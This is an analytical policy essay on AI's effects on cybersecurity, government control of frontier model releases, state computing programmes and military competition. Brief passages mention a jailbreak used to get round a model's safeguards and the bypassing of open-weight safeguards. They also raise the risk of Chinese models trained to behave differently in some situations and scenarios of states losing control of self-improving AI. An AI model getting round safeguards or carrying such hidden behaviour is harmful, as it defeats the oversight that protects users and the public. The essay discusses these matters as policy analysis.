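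By Slayton's reasoning, AI changes the balance by making skilled work cheaper, and those with the greatest shortage of skilled people may gain most. Attackers face this shortage when they choose small targets. Suppose an expert who charges $100 an hour needs 20 hours for an attack and succeeds once in ten attempts. Each success costs $20,000, so a firm with less than that to steal is not worth attacking. AISI paid roughly $85 for one attempt with Claude Opus 4.6. Even if a model succeeded only once in a hundred attempts, each success would cost $8,500. These success rates are invented, and real attackers have other costs, such as selling the data and avoiding arrest. Even so, cheaper attempts should make more small firms worth attacking, and the price of an attempt is falling.

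*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that cheap AI-enabled attacks will expose "trailing-edge" organisations, which have old software and few security staff. Many of these organisations have spent little on security, arguably rationally, because attackers seldom bothered with them. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use, so a firm that merely catches up with today's best practice would still be too slow.

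The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a similar warning in June 2026. Its agencies expected advanced hacking ability to become widely available despite the companies' attempts to restrict it, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months." CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* notes that the statement cited no secret evidence, but the British measurements point to the same conclusion. The agencies repeated long-standing advice to replace outdated systems, install patches quickly, disconnect machines that do not need the internet, control who can log in, and plan for attacks.

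The strongest argument on the other side is that AI speeds up patching. AI can write a repair in less than an hour, and a software maker can run such a system on its own code before anyone outside sees the code. But patches still have to be installed. A hospital may have to wait until it can take a scanner out of service, and the maker of an old industrial controller may no longer exist. An attacker can also compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the patch fixed, so releasing patches faster briefly increases the danger for anyone slow to install them.

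Formal verification could eliminate some software flaws. Engineers write a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that a program can never fail in specified ways. In 2015 a DARPA project gave hackers six weeks and control of one part of a drone helicopter's computer. They could not reach the flight controls from there, because a formally verified operating-system core, seL4, kept the parts separate. seL4 had taken about 20 person-years to write and prove. AI models can now write many such proofs, which makes the method practical for far more software. A proof still covers only what the engineers thought to specify, and it does not help when an employee gives away a password.

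Well-funded defenders have good reason to expect to gain an advantage over attackers, perhaps within a few years. The next few years look worse for a rural water company, which gets faster patches and verified software last. The public evidence is stronger for the water company's risk than for the well-funded defenders' advantage. Every campaign that Woodward and Rogoyski describe used familiar weaknesses such as unpatched machines and default passwords, and no published study shows successful attacks becoming rarer where defenders have adopted AI.

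### How agencies get the models

Anthropic and OpenAI first gave their strongest cyber models to selected customers. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber admit organisations that defend important software or networks, so they can look for flaws in their own systems before attackers have equally good tools. Governments also joined as customers, and access was uneven.

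In spring 2026 the NSA and CAISI had Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but CISA did not. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* reports that the White House was still negotiating wider access. The NSA's access was odd because it belongs to the Defense Department, which was then trying to exclude Anthropic from its contracts. CISA's lack of access was also odd, because the agency was already short of staff and advises the utilities and local governments that Murphy and Stone worry about most. In June President Trump ordered CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such models, which would be difficult because CISA had been unable to get one itself.

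Cyber Command received its first dedicated AI budget in 2026 and is trying not to depend on any supplier. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Axios that the command was building systems in which operators could switch between models, including Chinese open-weight ones. He said that it was testing different degrees of human supervision but would never release a tool without a person in control. An agency can run a Chinese model on its own closed network without sending data to China, but the developer could have trained the model to behave differently in some situations, which is hard to rule out by testing.

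Britain has published a plan for a defensive system called Cyber Shield. Under the NCSC's blueprint, two groups of AI agents would work together continuously, one searching networks for weaknesses as an attacker would and the other fixing them and responding to intrusions. Woodward and Rogoyski treat it as a vision rather than a working system. The NCSC has called for defenders to adopt AI at least as fast as attackers, although current tools are hard to validate and to fit safely into live networks. If the agents ran on American models, Britain would also need continued permission to use them, which became a practical concern in June 2026.

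### The controls of June 2026

In a letter that Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mythos 5 was available only to selected organisations, while Fable 5 was a version for the general public with stronger safeguards. BIS gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court brief from a nonprofit that later sued the government for records.

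Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. It gave its account the same day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter did not explain the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The flaws Fable found in a demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too.

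Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government has not published its evidence. But CyberScoop, which traces the decision to a report from Amazon's security researchers, likewise found that older Claude models and Chinese open-weight models could already do what the report described. The shutdown took a tool away from defenders when the Five Eyes agencies were urging them to move faster, and if CyberScoop is right, it took little away from attackers.

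The government relaxed the controls in two stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). About 100 American organisations regained access, and Anthropic's foreign employees could work on the model again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the 12 June controls entirely, after Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks proactively. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July with tighter safeguards, after a 19-day absence.

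American export controls had previously covered chips and, briefly on paper, the weights of closed models. This was the first time officials had enforced them against the use of a running model. Using American software over the internet from abroad had not generally counted as receiving an export. BIS also acted through a letter to one company, so it did not have to publish criteria or ask for comments first.

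### The "voluntary framework"

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that promised that models would not need licences. He had been due to sign an earlier version on 21 May, with company leaders present, but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had phoned him that morning with objections, including that voluntary review might turn into licensing. The signed order cut the time the government could have with a model before release from up to 90 days to up to 30.

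The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a process in which a developer asks whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using secret tests of the model's cyber abilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to anyone else outside the company. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of important infrastructure, who get the model before general release. Because the partners get access after the government does, the public may have to wait much longer than a month.

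Officials had 60 days to work out the details and finished on 31 July, a day early. They went through the document with the large AI companies on 4 August and decided not to publish it, Forlini (2026) reported. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but smaller developers could not find out which models it covers or how to become a trusted partner. In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the text, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

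Protect Democracy's lawsuit has produced an index of the records but none of the records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index. The framework is seven pages long. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared for early access to a model. The first dates from 25 June, so officials were approving partners five weeks before the framework was finished. The government withheld the framework partly on national security grounds. That is hard to reconcile with the order, which classifies only the testing process, or with officials having shown the text to private companies.

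CAISI, the main testing centre, may also be losing some of its independence. Its name now includes "super intelligence", and it goes by CAISSI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Under that arrangement, political officials would receive a technical judgement about a model before anyone else did.

### Whether it amounts to licensing

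On paper the framework is not a licensing system, because the order explicitly rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* called the order timid. An article in Just Security argued that a president could not impose licensing without an act of Congress and that the courts would quickly stop an attempt. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the May draft was about as mild as a serious response could be. They warned that without an orderly process the government would still get involved, but through private contacts and with no stable rules.

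On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked it to limit the release. On 8 July the administration reportedly cleared the model for wide release. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a de facto licensing regime that companies could not really refuse. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion, arguing that the controls on Anthropic serve as a standing threat to any company that refuses.

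The critics have the stronger argument. Just Security's legal point may be correct, but it gives companies little protection in practice. BIS relied on an existing export-control law, even if it stretched that law, and a customer that sued on 23 June had barely begun its case when the controls ended. A company facing weeks without its main product is likely to settle long before a judge rules. However, there are only two known cases, and both date from before the framework was finished. Developers may since have released covered models without any pressure, but outsiders cannot tell because the government keeps the rules and decisions secret.

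This arrangement has no visible equivalent of the protections in ordinary licensing, where a company can usually read the criteria, expect a decision by a certain date and appeal if it loses. The Center for American Progress points out that an administration could favour a political ally's access to a model, or delay a competitor's product, without anyone finding out, though it does not claim that this has happened. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, with disclosure and court review. Anthropic takes a similar position. On the day of the shutdown, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

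### What allied governments concluded

Allied governments lost access on 12 June along with everyone else, and the rules at first made no exception for them. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski draw the same lesson for defence. A hospital or power company can plan for a supplier's failure, but the supplier cannot offer a remedy when its own government orders it to stop. The episode strengthened the case for sovereign AI, at least for keeping open-weight models on domestic machines. But Beijing could cut off the supply of new Chinese models, perhaps after someone used one against a Chinese target.

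Security cooperation continued nonetheless. Britain signed the Five Eyes warning while Fable was unavailable, and AISI published the Kimi K3 assessment with its American counterpart three weeks after the controls ended. AISI had also helped to test Fable's safeguards before its release. It is unclear whether the framework allows companies to share models with foreign governments, a question Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions*. If the United States insists on getting models first, British testers could receive them weeks later than before, or only after American officials approve them as a partner.

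### The case for control and the problem of open weights

The government's best argument is that defenders who get a model like Mythos Preview first can repair some of the flaws it finds before attackers get the same help. Anthropic reported that the model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A company that must earn back the cost of training has a strong incentive to shorten that head start, and it cannot know what an intelligence agency knows about hostile groups. Safeguards alone are not enough either, since Anthropic itself doubts that any developer can currently make a jailbreak-proof model.

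All this assumes that someone can control access to the model, which is true only of closed models. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor for misuse or withdraw the model, and CAISI notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights. Renting the 64 accelerators it needs would cost about $3,000 a day at $2 an hour each, which is too much for most amateurs but very little for a criminal group or an intelligence service.

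American officials have no authority over what Moonshot publishes. Axios reported in August that the White House had also left open models out of its framework, so an American company might avoid review by publishing its weights. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, warned in June that restrictions on American models could slow their developers and help Chinese competitors sell abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. But the knowledge spread through published research and free software, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the rules. The comparison is imperfect because anyone could write an encryption program on a home computer, while training a frontier model takes a very large data centre.

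Controls on closed models can therefore delay the spread of these abilities by months at best. They also delay access for defenders, and how much this harms them depends on how Chinese developers make progress. If Chinese developers improve at their own pace, other defenders lose part of their lead while government testers review a finished American model. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, the 30-day review could use up between a seventh and a quarter of the lead, and the 90 days in the May draft could have used up as much as three-quarters. If Chinese developers instead learn largely by training on the answers of released American models, a later release slows them down too, and the review harms defenders much less.

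## Whether state computing programmes speed up AI development

Governments have sped up AI mainly by paying for research, data and early chips that companies later turned into products. No government is known to have trained a model that matched the best commercial ones. In the 1980s, Japan and the United States each had a ten-year plan to build intelligent machines. Neither met that goal, but both efforts produced useful results.

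### Five ways a programme could help

| What the state does | What would show that it worked |
|---|---|
| Trains frontier models | Its model matches the best commercial ones on release |
| Gives researchers machine time | Leading developers adopt methods found on public machines |
| Buys early from chip makers | Prices fall, or firms survive, because the state bought first |
| Opens state data | Models perform better with the data than without them |
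| Spreads the use of AI | Productivity rises more where the programme operates than in similar places where it does not |

In every case the question is also whether the same progress would have come anyway, and how much later.

The evidence that state computing programmes speed up AI development is weakest for model training. Swiss universities trained Apertus, an open model released in September 2025, on the national supercomputer Alps. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 6 × 10^24 operations. Training Grok 4, released two months earlier, took about 80 times as many. Apertus met its developers' aims of openness and wide language coverage, but it was never near the frontier.

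Of the ways states try to speed up AI development, opening data has the best record. In 1971 an American national laboratory set up the Protein Data Bank, a free archive of protein structures that public funders have supported ever since. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on about 170,000 of those structures, which no company could have produced on its own in a reasonable time. Developers likewise trained AI weather models on decades of records compiled by a European intergovernmental centre. China's current five-year plan calls for national collections of AI training data and for companies to get more data from state-funded science. In DigiChina's forum on the plan, the translator Ben Murphy asks who will decide which companies receive the data, and how much.

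Early government purchases helped the first integrated circuits reach a commercial market. American military and space programmes bought nearly all of them in 1962, at an average price of $50. By 1968 the average price had fallen to $2.33 and private customers bought most of the output. Nvidia does not need early government orders today, but Huawei and small British chip designers might.

The value of computing time is harder to trace. AlexNet, the neural network that set off the current wave of AI, came from a publicly funded university group in Toronto in 2012 and ran on two gaming GPUs. The state contributed years of research grants, and a supercomputer would have added little. Comparable experiments now often need far more chips than a university owns.

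### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. Programmers would write facts and rules as logical statements, and the computer would answer a question by searching for a proof. Given the facts that Aiko is Ben's mother and Ben is Chie's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it could infer that Aiko is Chie's grandmother. Workstations of the time made about 100,000 such inferences per second. MITI wanted between 100 million and a billion, and planned to reach that speed by running many processors in parallel.

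The ministry set up a research institute together with Japanese computer companies. Including a two-year follow-up, the project cost a little under 57 billion yen, or about $320 million. That was well under 1 percent of what Japan's electronics industry spent on research over the same years.

Rivalry was part of the project's purpose from the start. Foreigners accused Japan of living off their ideas, and the organisers wanted to answer them with original research that anyone could read. Abroad, the project looked more like an attempt to take over the computer industry. The American AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned of this in a popular book in 1983, and the United States, the European Community and Britain, which Japan had earlier invited to join the project, started programmes of their own.

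The institute built five parallel computers, along with programs for legal reasoning and for proving theorems, but found hardly any customers. Ordinary workstations improved so quickly that they overtook the special hardware. Logic programming also suited parallel machines less well than the planners had hoped. To keep many processors busy, the language had to follow one line of proof without going back to try others, which removed much of what had made logic programming attractive.

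Sun's workstations, which were among the machines that overtook Japan's, grew out of a Stanford design that DARPA had helped to pay for. Loosely managed US research grants therefore did better than Japan's detailed plan, which complicates the claim, often made, that the Japanese project proves governments cannot pick winners in technology. Defenders of the project point to the researchers it trained and its work on parallel software. A MITI committee also judged it a success, though the committee had an interest in justifying the money. The planners correctly expected AI to need thousands of processors working together, but they were wrong about what those processors would run, and a ten-year plan built around one programming method gave them little chance to change course.

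### DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly in response to Japan, and the Pentagon spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman describe its goal as a machine that would see, hear, speak and think like a human. Under the plan, new chips would go into new parallel computers, which would run new AI software for a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. By 1985 DARPA had 92 projects under way at 60 institutions.

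The teams never integrated the layers, which insiders blamed on poor organisation and poor communication between the teams. In 1987 Jack Schwartz took over the DARPA office in charge, decided that AI was not the next big advance, and cut AI funding deeply.

Individual projects did better than the plan as a whole. The driverless vehicle could follow a road by the mid-1980s, and related work at Carnegie Mellon University produced a van that a small neural network could steer. In 1995 a later car from the same laboratory steered itself almost all the way from Pittsburgh to San Diego. DART, a program for planning military transport, went into use in 1991 for the Gulf War. According to a widely repeated estimate, by 1995 it had saved as much money as DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years. The estimate is difficult to check because it depends on what the shipments would have cost without the program.

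DARPA also bought early from computer makers. It was a major customer of Thinking Machines, a Massachusetts company that built computers with thousands of simple processors. Researchers learned a lot about parallel computing from these purchases, but the company went bankrupt in 1994, after government orders fell.

The dispute about this programme is mostly over how to measure its results. It failed to meet its own stated goal, but if DART saved as much as its supporters say, the programme paid for itself several times over. However, judging it by DART alone means picking its one great success in hindsight. A fair assessment would compare all the results with what the same researchers would have done on ordinary grants, which nobody can observe. It is clearer that rivalry helped to raise money but was a poor guide to the actual threat. The Japanese project that helped to justify a billion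 dollars of American spending ended without an important commercial product.

### The proposal for an AI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, cited rivalry with China when it recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every intellectual task. The commission wanted multi-year contracts for AI and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give their supplies its highest priority rating, so that manufacturers would have to fill those orders first.

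Unlike a company, a state could pool the chips of several rival companies for one very large training run, speed up permits for power lines, and protect model weights with the kind of security it uses for weapons designs. It could also fund safety tests that a company in a hurry might skip. These advantages would matter much more if the first country to reach AGI gained a lasting lead than if rivals caught up within months, as Chinese developers mostly have so far.

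Much of what the original Manhattan Project supplied was money, and AI companies are not short of that. In its most expensive year the project took about 0.4 percent of American output, which would be roughly $130 billion today. By Chan's count in April 2026, the four main American hyperscalers planned to spend $650 billion that year, about five times as much. The wartime physicists also knew roughly how a bomb would work and would know when they had one. AGI has no agreed test or settled design, so a crash programme to build it would start from a position closer to Japan's in 1982, when it launched its Fifth Generation computer project, than to that of Los Alamos in 1943.

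In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) objects to the nuclear comparison itself. Only the president can order a nuclear launch, while the heads of a few companies can decide to release a model to the public. The harm from a model comes later, when other people misuse it. She wants the US government to have more time to deal with such threats, and a race to AGI would give it less.

American policy since then has resembled a crash programme more in language than in substance. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", and the order for the Genesis Mission made the same comparison nine months later. But the mission applies AI to science rather than trying to build AGI. Its resources are also spread across many projects. Of the first 278, universities lead 168, national laboratories 87 and companies 19, according to Huxiu. Congress is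 not known to have funded anything like the commission's proposal, and private companies still train the frontier models. The government has intervened more in who may buy chips and when a company may release a model.

China's drive to make every part of the semiconductor supply chain at home may be the closest thing to a Manhattan Project, a comparison that Chan makes. The country's five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve this. A crash programme suits this goal better than it suits AGI because ASML already sells the machines that China wants to copy, so Chinese engineers know that the task is possible and will know when they have finished.

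### Whether computing power is the constraint

A crash programme would spend most of its money on computing power, so its value depends on whether more computing produces better models. Some of the best recent evidence comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on 4 December 2026. In it, Kaplan (2026) credits better algorithms with most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. However, in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

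A run of 10^26 operations is within the reach of many governments. At 40 percent of peak 8-bit speed it needs about 35 million hours on H100 chips:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 1.98 × 10^15 per second) ≈ 1.26 × 10^11 seconds ≈ 35 million hours

At $2 an hour, a run of this size would cost about $70 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The run would therefore be less than 1 percent of that quarter's bill. Much of the rest presumably goes on serving customers and on experiments. Researchers need computing power to find out which algorithms work, which explains how Kaplan can credit algorithms with most of the progress and still call computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

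Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combined the results of many tests on a single scale and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which would let a developer match last year's model with a sixth of the computing. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes a small experiment that combined the public model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public training data of each year, and tested the results on fairly easy questions. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or less than twofold a year.

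Scale partly explains the gap between the two estimates. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, and covered only the first stage of training. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements bring larger gains in larger runs. In his hypothetical example, a design that uses only part of the model for each token makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A university that can afford only the smaller run might test the idea and drop it, so progress in algorithms depends partly on computing power.

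METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI has sped up Anthropic's work. Its researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up, according to a summary by Globaia. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

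Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks the 80 percent gives AI too much credit. He uses a simple model in which research labour, human or AI, and computing power for experiments combine:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, while doubling both labour and chips speeds it up by a factor of 2. When AI produces more ideas, a company has good reason to buy more chips to test them. He attributes much of the speed-up to those chips, which leaves AI's own share below half. The exponents are assumptions, though he argues that his conclusion does not depend on this exact equation.

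This suggests that a government would need more than one big machine to catch up with the leading companies. It could pay for the final training run, but it would lack the companies' methods, which they increasingly keep secret, and the computing power to rediscover them. Extra public money would make little difference to companies that already spend billions every quarter. But Chan told Congress that university researchers lack the machines for long-term work with no immediate commercial use, and that existing federal help is fragmented. He wants a larger programme to give them computing power. The evidence supports him, provided that the programme gives some teams enough chips to test ideas at a realistic scale instead of giving every applicant a little.

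### Leading at the frontier or spreading AI

Chan also argues that American companies are trying to reach AGI first, while Chinese policymakers mainly want to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care, science and government. He points to China's cheap open-weight models, which have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and to its strength in robots. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. He says the United States would have a decisive advantage if the contest were only about computing power and AGI, but he expects the country that gets the most economic and social benefit from AI to win.

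Rhodium Group instead attributes China's emphasis on cheap, widely used models largely to American chip controls, and finds that China "has not abandoned the frontier race". Tang Jie, who founded the Chinese developer Zhipu, told his staff in July 2026 that the company was still pursuing AGI. Chan accepts that DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about AGI, and that a shortage of chips and money shapes what Chinese companies do. Rhodium and Chan mainly disagree about what China would do if it had more chips.

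Two pieces of evidence favour Chan. China's 2017 national AI plan already aimed to spread AI through the economy, five years before the broad American chip controls. When Washington later allowed sales of the H200, Beijing kept most of the chips out, whereas a government that put frontier AI first would probably have let its developers buy them. But Beijing has not ruled out a frontier effort. In DigiChina's forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes that the new five-year plan mentions exploring AGI, and the plan also orders studies of very large AI clusters. Spreading AI looks like a real Chinese priority, and the chip shortage seems to have made China focus on it more than it otherwise would.

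The contrast also oversimplifies the American approach. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute finds "striking similarities" between China's plan and the US government's AI Action Plan. Both plans are meant to speed up AI development and widen its use, and both support open models. He sees the state's role as the biggest difference, since Washington mostly wants to remove obstacles while Beijing wants to organise supply.

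It is hard to tell from China's targets whether its approach is working. The government wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent "penetration" by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A factory could presumably count towards these targets by installing an AI assistant that nobody uses. Arcesati would instead measure output per worker in each industry, and she doubts that wide adoption will automatically raise it.

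Wider use of AI can also speed up its development if customers' payments fund the next generation of models. American developers earn far more from their closed models than Chinese developers earn from open-weight ones. China's open models may therefore reach more users but bring in less money for the chips and experiments needed to build better models. The state or a rich parent company could make up the difference.

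## Whether state computing programmes change military competition

Military staffs already plan strikes much faster with AI. There is less evidence that having more computers gives a country a military advantage. Governments still act as if it does, and their fear of each other's computers affects the competition whether or not they are right.

### From computing power to military advantage

Extra computing power must produce better models before it can help a country's armed forces. The armed forces must then adopt those models, engineers must test the resulting systems in realistic conditions, and troops must train with them.

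More computing power leads to better AI models, but companies train the best ones, mainly for commercial customers. Nuclear weapons simulation is the main case in which a government's own supercomputer directly serves a military purpose.

The evidence on adoption is stronger, and some of it comes from war. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a policy analysis that the Austrian Institute for International Affairs produced with Austria's defence ministry, collects reports from Iran, Gaza and Ukraine. In February 2026 the Pentagon's Maven system, which used Anthropic's Claude, helped planners choose more than 1,000 Iranian targets in 24 hours. American forces went on to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. In earlier testing, a Maven team of 20 people matched the speed of a 2,000-person targeting staff from the 2003 Iraq war.

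This took surprisingly little computing power. Späth gives Maven's peak use as about 20 billion tokens a day. Suppose that the model uses 100 billion weights for each token, which is a guess because Anthropic does not publish the number. At two operations per weight, the daily total is

2 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^10 = 4 × 10^21 operations.

An H100 running at a tenth of its peak 8-bit speed does about 1.7 × 10^19 operations a day, so roughly 230 of them could handle the workload. Even if it took ten times as many, that would be less than 0.2 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Many governments could afford that many chips. It is much harder to get a model as good as Claude onto a secret network and connect it to satellites and command posts.

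A count of targets also does not measure military success. The United States already had far stronger air forces than Iran, and the figures do not show how many targets were correctly identified or what the strikes achieved. The same problem applies to Gaza, where the Israeli military reportedly went from about 50 targets a year to about 100 a day with an AI system called the Gospel. An increase of that size may partly reflect a lower standard for what counts as a target.

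Ukraine is the best evidence against a simple link between national computing power and military strength. It has no large AI data centre, yet more than 200 Ukrainian companies work on AI-powered drones. Some of these drones carry a small computer that can follow a target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. Späth reports that in April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a Russian position using only unmanned machines. Ukraine's advantage came from constant testing against a real enemy, which a country at peace cannot easily copy.

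Testing and training get less attention than computing power. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its independent weapons-testing office by about half while it was buying more AI. China's military has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has had few chances to learn how its systems fail in combat. A better-equipped army can also lose to one with better methods. In 1940 France and Britain had about as many tanks as Germany, many of them better armoured, but the Germans grouped their tanks together, fitted them with radios and trained crews to use the tanks and radios.

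### The security dilemma

A state that arms itself for protection can frighten a rival into arming too, which may leave both less safe. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when outsiders cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Computing power fits the second condition because a state can use the same data centre to design drugs one month and search foreign networks for flaws the next.

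Official American and Chinese texts contain the language one would expect in a security dilemma. When the US Commerce Department restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, it said that China used advanced computing to develop weapons and speed up military decisions. In its 2019 defence white paper, China accused the United States of having "provoked and intensified competition among major countries". Martin Chorzempa, writing in DigiChina's forum, quotes the American AI Action Plan's aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". China writes in its new five-year plan of winning "the strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition".

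Each side also describes its efforts as a response to the other's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said before the September summit that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead. They expected further American controls and thought these would push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

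Official language is weak evidence of motive because officials who want money have good reason to mention a rival, and the timing of decisions is a better test. China's plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous one, but ChatGPT and the American chip controls both arrived between the two plans, so either could explain the increase.

| Decision | Rival's earlier move | Domestic reason | Better explanation |
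|---|---|---|---|
| US exascale order, 2015 | China had led the TOP500 since 2013 | Science and care of nuclear weapons | Both |
| China's "East Data, West Computing", 2022 | No close trigger; broad US chip controls came later that year | Cheap power and growth in the west | Domestic |
| US chip controls, October 2022 | Chinese military use of advanced computing | Little | Rivalry |
| China's limits on H200 imports, 2026 | Years of US controls | Protection for domestic chip makers | Both |
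| US hyperscalers' investment, 2026 | None needed | Demand from customers | Domestic |

Rivalry explains the contest over chips much better than it explains total spending on computers. American public spending has hardly followed the talk of a race. For example, the administration asked for almost no increase in the combined 2027 budget for the Energy Department's science and AI offices. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) puts American private investment in AI at nearly $300 billion in 2025, compared with just over $7 billion in direct federal AI contracts in 2026.

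Commercial spending can still alarm a rival and create a security dilemma, even if neither government started the construction. If an American company builds a huge data centre and then signs agreements with the Pentagon, Chinese planners have to consider what the Pentagon could do with the data centre. American planners have the same difficulty with Huawei's site at Horinger.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

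Some analysts think this fear could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) claim that states will deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

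The argument starts from a possible "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely. Ten thousand copies of a system that works 100 times as fast as a person might compress ten years of progress into one. The state that controlled the result could find a weapon that overturns the nuclear balance, for instance by locating every submarine or stopping incoming missiles. If the state lost control of the AI, everyone would suffer. Rivals would lose either way, so they would have a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would not start one.

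*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes threatened sabotage ranging from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to, in extreme cases, the destruction of data centres or chip factories. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat physical attack as a last resort.

This works only if a rival detects the attempt in time. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a satellite image does not show whether the chips inside are automating AI research or answering customers' questions. The decisive step might also be a new algorithm running in a known data centre. It is also unclear when an attempt begins, since a rival could see the speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic as the start of recursive self-improvement or as an ordinary improvement in tools.

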